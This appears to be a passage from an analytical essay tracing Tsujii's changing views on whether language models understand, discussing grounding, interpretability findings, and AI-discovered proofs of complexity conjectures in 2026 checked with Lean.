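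Pronoun puzzles raise a further difficulty because researchers have used them to test machine understanding for decades, and the web contains many of them with their answers. In a well-known 1972 example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Tsujii's passage appears to be his own, so the model's training data probably didn't include that exact text, but it almost certainly included similar puzzles. The model's right answers could therefore be partly due to training on those puzzles. That would not rule out understanding, since people also do better on familiar problems.

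Other researchers would reject Tsujii's description of what the models do. Shohei Higashiyama, in *大規模言語モデル時代の機械翻訳の展望* ("The outlook for machine translation in the age of large language models"), adopts a definition of machine translation as statistical symbol processing that turns one string of characters into another, whereas human translators research the background of the original to produce a document that serves the same purpose. Niimi treats knowledge as a by-product of learning grammar, while Tsujii treats translation as a by-product of understanding. But describing the mechanism does not settle what a system can do, because one that processes strings statistically might, as a result, also apply general knowledge to new situations. Only testing it on unusual cases or examining the inside of the network can show whether it does.

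The model's explanation of "above" is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because it is exactly what a person would write, and LLMs learn to produce such text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

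Tsujii's case does not depend on the explanation, however, because the model had already changed "on" to "above" before he asked for one. The study by Lindsey and colleagues also contains evidence in his favour. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the new answer, so the model was combining two facts through an intermediate step. This shows that an LLM can do more than associate words that often occur together, although it does not show that the same thing happened with the lamp.

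The trials are still weak evidence, because there are only a few of them, Tsujii reports no failures, and nobody can repeat them exactly without knowing the model. They illustrate situational understanding well and make it plausible that LLMs have some, but they cannot show how reliable it is.

### A change of mind and a narrower concept

One could try to reconcile the three essays by reading "understanding" in a different sense in each. On this reading, Tsujii denied critical understanding in 2023, when his evidence was false statements, and affirmed situational understanding in 2025, when his evidence was prepositions and pronouns. He could hold both views at once, because a model may work out who called the police in a story without evaluating whether the story is true.

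This accounts for only part of the difference. In 2023 he also wrote that ChatGPT merely seems to understand instructions and the text it works on. Understanding an instruction does not require checking whether it is true. He was treating good behaviour as an appearance to explain away, whereas in 2025 he treated the same kind of behaviour as evidence of understanding.

His remarks on summaries support the same conclusion. In 2024, Tsujii contrasted ChatGPT with an expert who understands the content. A year later, he listed summarising papers among the things LLMs do extremely well, and observed that researchers used to think such tasks required a knowledge-based understanding of the text. He had first used summarising as evidence against understanding, then as evidence for it. The two remarks could be reconciled by saying that an expert's summary also involves judging the paper, but Tsujii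 did not draw that distinction in 2024.

Better models probably contributed to the shift, but Tsujii also seems to have changed his mind. In 2025 he said that understanding came to machine translation with the building of LLMs in general, which includes the models he was writing about in 2023.

Tsujii probably changed his mind about situational understanding, but he has not said that he changed it about critical understanding. The 2025 essay does not discuss whether models can examine truth or judge value. By then he was using "understanding" mainly to mean grasping a described situation, so he could say that models understand without returning to his earlier objections. The lamp trial shows how different the two abilities can be. The model correctly worked out what follows if a lamp hangs from the ceiling, but Tsujii had told it that the lamp was there, and it had no way to check.

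## Grounding and reasoning: what text alone leaves out

The model in Tsujii's lamp trial could not see the ceiling. Tsujii had described this handicap in general terms in 2023. An LLM works only on language, which he wrote lies between the physical world and the world of knowledge and reflects both, like a shadow. By the world of knowledge he meant the sciences and technologies that people have built up to understand and control their surroundings.

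The sentence "this drug lowers blood pressure", for example, rests on measurements of patients' blood pressure and pharmacologists' explanation of how the drug acts. The model gets only the sentence and others like it. Tsujii therefore thought language models lacked two links. One would connect them to cameras, microphones, robots and self-driving cars, which he considered the most immediate technical task. The other would connect them to explicit knowledge that people have established as true, such as scientific laws. He expected this second link to reduce hallucination. His team's health coach, which had a separate store of guidelines, was a small version of it.

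In 2025 Tsujii kept most of this view but assessed the LLM more favorably. He still held that text is detached from the physical world, because people produce it only after they have perceived a situation or thought something through. But he now described the LLM as a technology of linguistic thought that developers should connect to senses and action. He called this arrangement the ultimate form of AI.

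In a 2017 essay, five years before ChatGPT was released, Tsujii gave the AIST centre the goals of embedding AI in the real world and building AI that can work with people. He wrote that AI researchers had traditionally picked problems they could study on their own, such as Go, shogi and automatic theorem proving. His centre would instead connect AI to sensors and robots, and work with doctors and factory engineers. Its early results included a robot that learned to fold a towel from a few demonstrations.

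### The apple on the table

Tsujii's 2025 example is a request to a robot: "Take the apple on the table and put it on the shelf." The robot must solve two problems before it moves. Symbol grounding means connecting the word "apple" to what apples are generally like, including their shape, colour and weight. Deictic reference means using that information to pick out the particular apple on this table. A robot that picks up a tomato has failed at symbol grounding. If it picks up an apple from a bowl across the room, it has grounded the word but failed at deictic reference.

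A text-only model can write that apples are round and often red, but it has no image to compare with the description. Tsujii thought that a multimodal model, which handles images or other signals as well as text, could identify the right apple if it had learned how the concept relates to sensor data. He added that a robot would also have to interpret the gesture when someone points at one of several apples, and adjust its grip to the object's shape, weight and centre of gravity.

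He considered *yamenasai* ("stop it") harder than "apple", which at least names a thing with a typical shape. In the translation trials he had told the model in words that a teacher was speaking to pupils who were chatting. A system with only a camera and a microphone would have to work this out, and in a classroom "stop it" could refer to many things. One pupil may be tapping a pen and another looking out of the window while two more whisper. The system would have to recognise that this is a lesson and apply the general knowledge that teachers object to talking during lessons. In Tsujii's view, LLMs already have such knowledge, and the difficulty is connecting sensor data to it. He did not expect a general solution soon, so he predicted that multimodal models would first succeed in restricted settings. One of his examples is a call centre, where two customers may type the same message although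 one of them is angry.

Systems that handle the apple request are called vision-language-action models. According to *WLA³* (2026), developers now commonly take a model already trained on pictures and text and adapt it to control a robot. π0.5 (2025) was trained on a mixture of data to help it cope with unfamiliar settings. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) addresses the transfer of skills between robots with different bodies. *APT* (2026) reports that such models generalise better to new instructions if the part that produces movements gets its own initial training.

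*APT* also cites a less encouraging study, *Robust skills, brittle grounding*, in which models had to pick among several objects. The models handled objects well but were unreliable at connecting instructions to them. Tsujii's apple example isolates this part of the task, and he had presented it as the tractable case.

### Does understanding require grounding?

In 2025, Tsujii saw grounding as the next engineering task for models that he believed already understood text. In *Language writ large* (2025), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad holds that a model without grounding does not understand at all. He argues that people connect words to things through their senses and movements, and that this lets them form statements that mean something and can be true or false. Definitions cannot replace this connection, because they explain words with other words. Someone who has seen horses and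 stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence, but only because they have already connected some words directly to the world.

Harnad also relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Suppose a program can hold a conversation in Chinese as well as a native speaker. Searle could carry out all its steps by hand and still not understand a word of Chinese, so he concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics usually reply that the whole system would understand Chinese, even though Searle would not. Harnad thinks the argument works against a chatbot but not against a robot, because seeing and grasping are not just computation and Searle could not become the robot by following its program.

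Much of the disagreement between Tsujii and Harnad is over what "understanding" means. Tsujii meant situational understanding. Harnad grants that ChatGPT has the practical side of understanding "to an astounding extent", but for him understanding also includes the experience of understanding, which he thinks ChatGPT lacks. The lamp trial could not change his mind because it tested only what the model could do with words.

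Tsujii and Harnad differ more over what a robot body would add. Tsujii expected a body to let a model handle situations nobody had described to it. Harnad sets a much higher standard, which is a robot whose words and actions nobody could distinguish from a person's. He thinks that even then, nobody could explain how or why it felt anything. Tsujii's view is more useful for deciding what to build because it leads to tasks a robot can pass or fail.

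Harnad admits that he did not expect ungrounded models to do so well. He suspects that language at this scale contains regularities that make up for part of what the models lack. If he is right, the lack of grounding hampers a model less when it translates a sentence than when it has to fetch an apple.

### Proteins and worked examples

Tsujii's best argument that text leaves out something reasoning needs comes from biology. In his 2021 award article, he described how experts infer that protein A probably takes part in an event because a similar protein, B, does. They judge similarity by the proteins' three-dimensional structures. Papers rarely state these similarities, so he expected models trained on papers to miss them. Formal classifications of proteins were too coarse to help. He proposed adding databases of protein structures and large collections of pathways, the networks of events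 in a cell.

He did not test the prediction, and it may be too strong. Papers sometimes mention that two proteins have a similar structure, and a model might infer other similarities from descriptions of the proteins' functions. But his argument does hold for any similarity that the text neither states nor implies. AlphaFold2, which greatly improved predictions of protein structure in 2020, supports his remedy. As he pointed out in 2023, it uses the transformer, as LLMs do, so the same design can handle protein structure when it has suitable data.

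By 2023 he was also impressed by how much reasoning a model could do with text alone. The worked arithmetic solutions he described are examples of chain-of-thought prompting. A user might show the model how to find the number of pens left when someone takes 5 from three boxes of 12, writing "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 5 = 31". The model then writes out similar steps for a new problem about eggs. This probably helps because the model can use what it has already written, including the intermediate result. This explanation does not account for why only very large models seemed able to do this, which puzzled him.

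Even so, he wrote in the same essay that LLMs could not create new knowledge from their own value judgement. In 2025 he listed programming, solving mathematical problems and proposing scientific hypotheses among their abilities.

### The proofs of 2026

The part of the 2023 claim about new knowledge is now clearly wrong. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for the variables in a certain kind of logical formula makes the whole formula true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double that minimum.

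*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and so eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, in 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

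A month later, both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Additions and multiplications alone are enough to compute the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that they are not enough for the permanent. No one yet knows whether a computer could find the permanent quickly by other means. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains Anthropic's result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Using only additions and multiplications, the permanent of an n-by-n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, which equals 2^(k log n). Fortnow called the theorem the most important result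 of the year so far in his field, computational complexity.

Later models count against Tsujii's claim, even though he was writing about the ChatGPT of 2023, because he based it on the fact that LLMs learn from text people have written, not on how one version performed. The proofs do not show that predicting text is enough, because developers also train these models in other ways. They also do not show how far general understanding supports mathematical skill, a question Tsujii left open in 2025, because we cannot tell from a proof which of a model's abilities produced it.

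### Whose value judgement?

Finding a proof involves judging which attempts are worth pursuing, and the models did this well. Researchers had a well-known programme for proving VP ≠ VNP based on algebraic geometry, but according to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove another conjecture, the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in autumn 2026. On his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes her as saying that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code". This is hard to reconcile with the view of Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch, who wrote in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that AI is combining known ideas and that current LLMs probably cannot produce new ones. Fortnow is more cautious in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). He has given up predicting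 what AI will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own.

The AI did not have to choose these questions, since the conjectures had been famous for decades and mathematicians already considered them worth settling. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, but Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. The models also seem to have judged poorly what human readers need. Moshkovitz could not read the unique games paper without AI help and found many of its citations irrelevant. This may be easy to improve, since Claude produced a clearer version when Fortnow asked for one.

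The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis shows how much a result's value can depend on the questions people were already asking. Fortnow expects the new algorithm never to beat existing programs in practice. But, as he explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) argues that theorems get their significance from the value people assign to them. He thinks AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

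Braverman's argument is about who has the authority to decide, so no proof could refute it, but Tsujii's claim about what models can do can be tested. For example, researchers could let models choose their own questions and see whether mathematicians later took them up. The 2026 proofs of old conjectures cannot provide that evidence.

### What a proof checker adds

Both 2026 results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct (Fortnow, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows. Lean rejects an invalid step however natural it sounds, while ordinary text has no such test.

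In Tsujii's terms, Lean gives the model a link to tested knowledge, at least within mathematics. The model does not have to judge truth reliably if it can propose proofs and Lean rejects the invalid ones. Models are also helping to build this link. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic describes how AI translated a known proof into a form that a computer can check.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Gasarch warns that someone may translate a statement incorrectly and then verify a different one. Suppose the intended theorem is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If the Lean version has "at most two", each prime can form a pair with itself, and the proof becomes trivial. People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with what they meant. They also have to decide whether it was worth proving. In *Our Days Are Numbered*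 (2025), Fortnow expected proof checkers to give referees more time for that decision.

Mathematics is also the subject in which text leaves out the least. Definitions, theorems and proofs can be written down in full, and in 2017 Tsujii had already contrasted automatic theorem proving with the real-world problems he wanted AI to solve. The other two abilities on his 2025 list are harder to check. Programmers can test a program, but tests may miss errors. A scientific hypothesis usually needs an experiment. If a model proposes that protein A takes part in an event because it resembles protein B, someone has to find out what protein A does in a cell, because Lean cannot check the claim.
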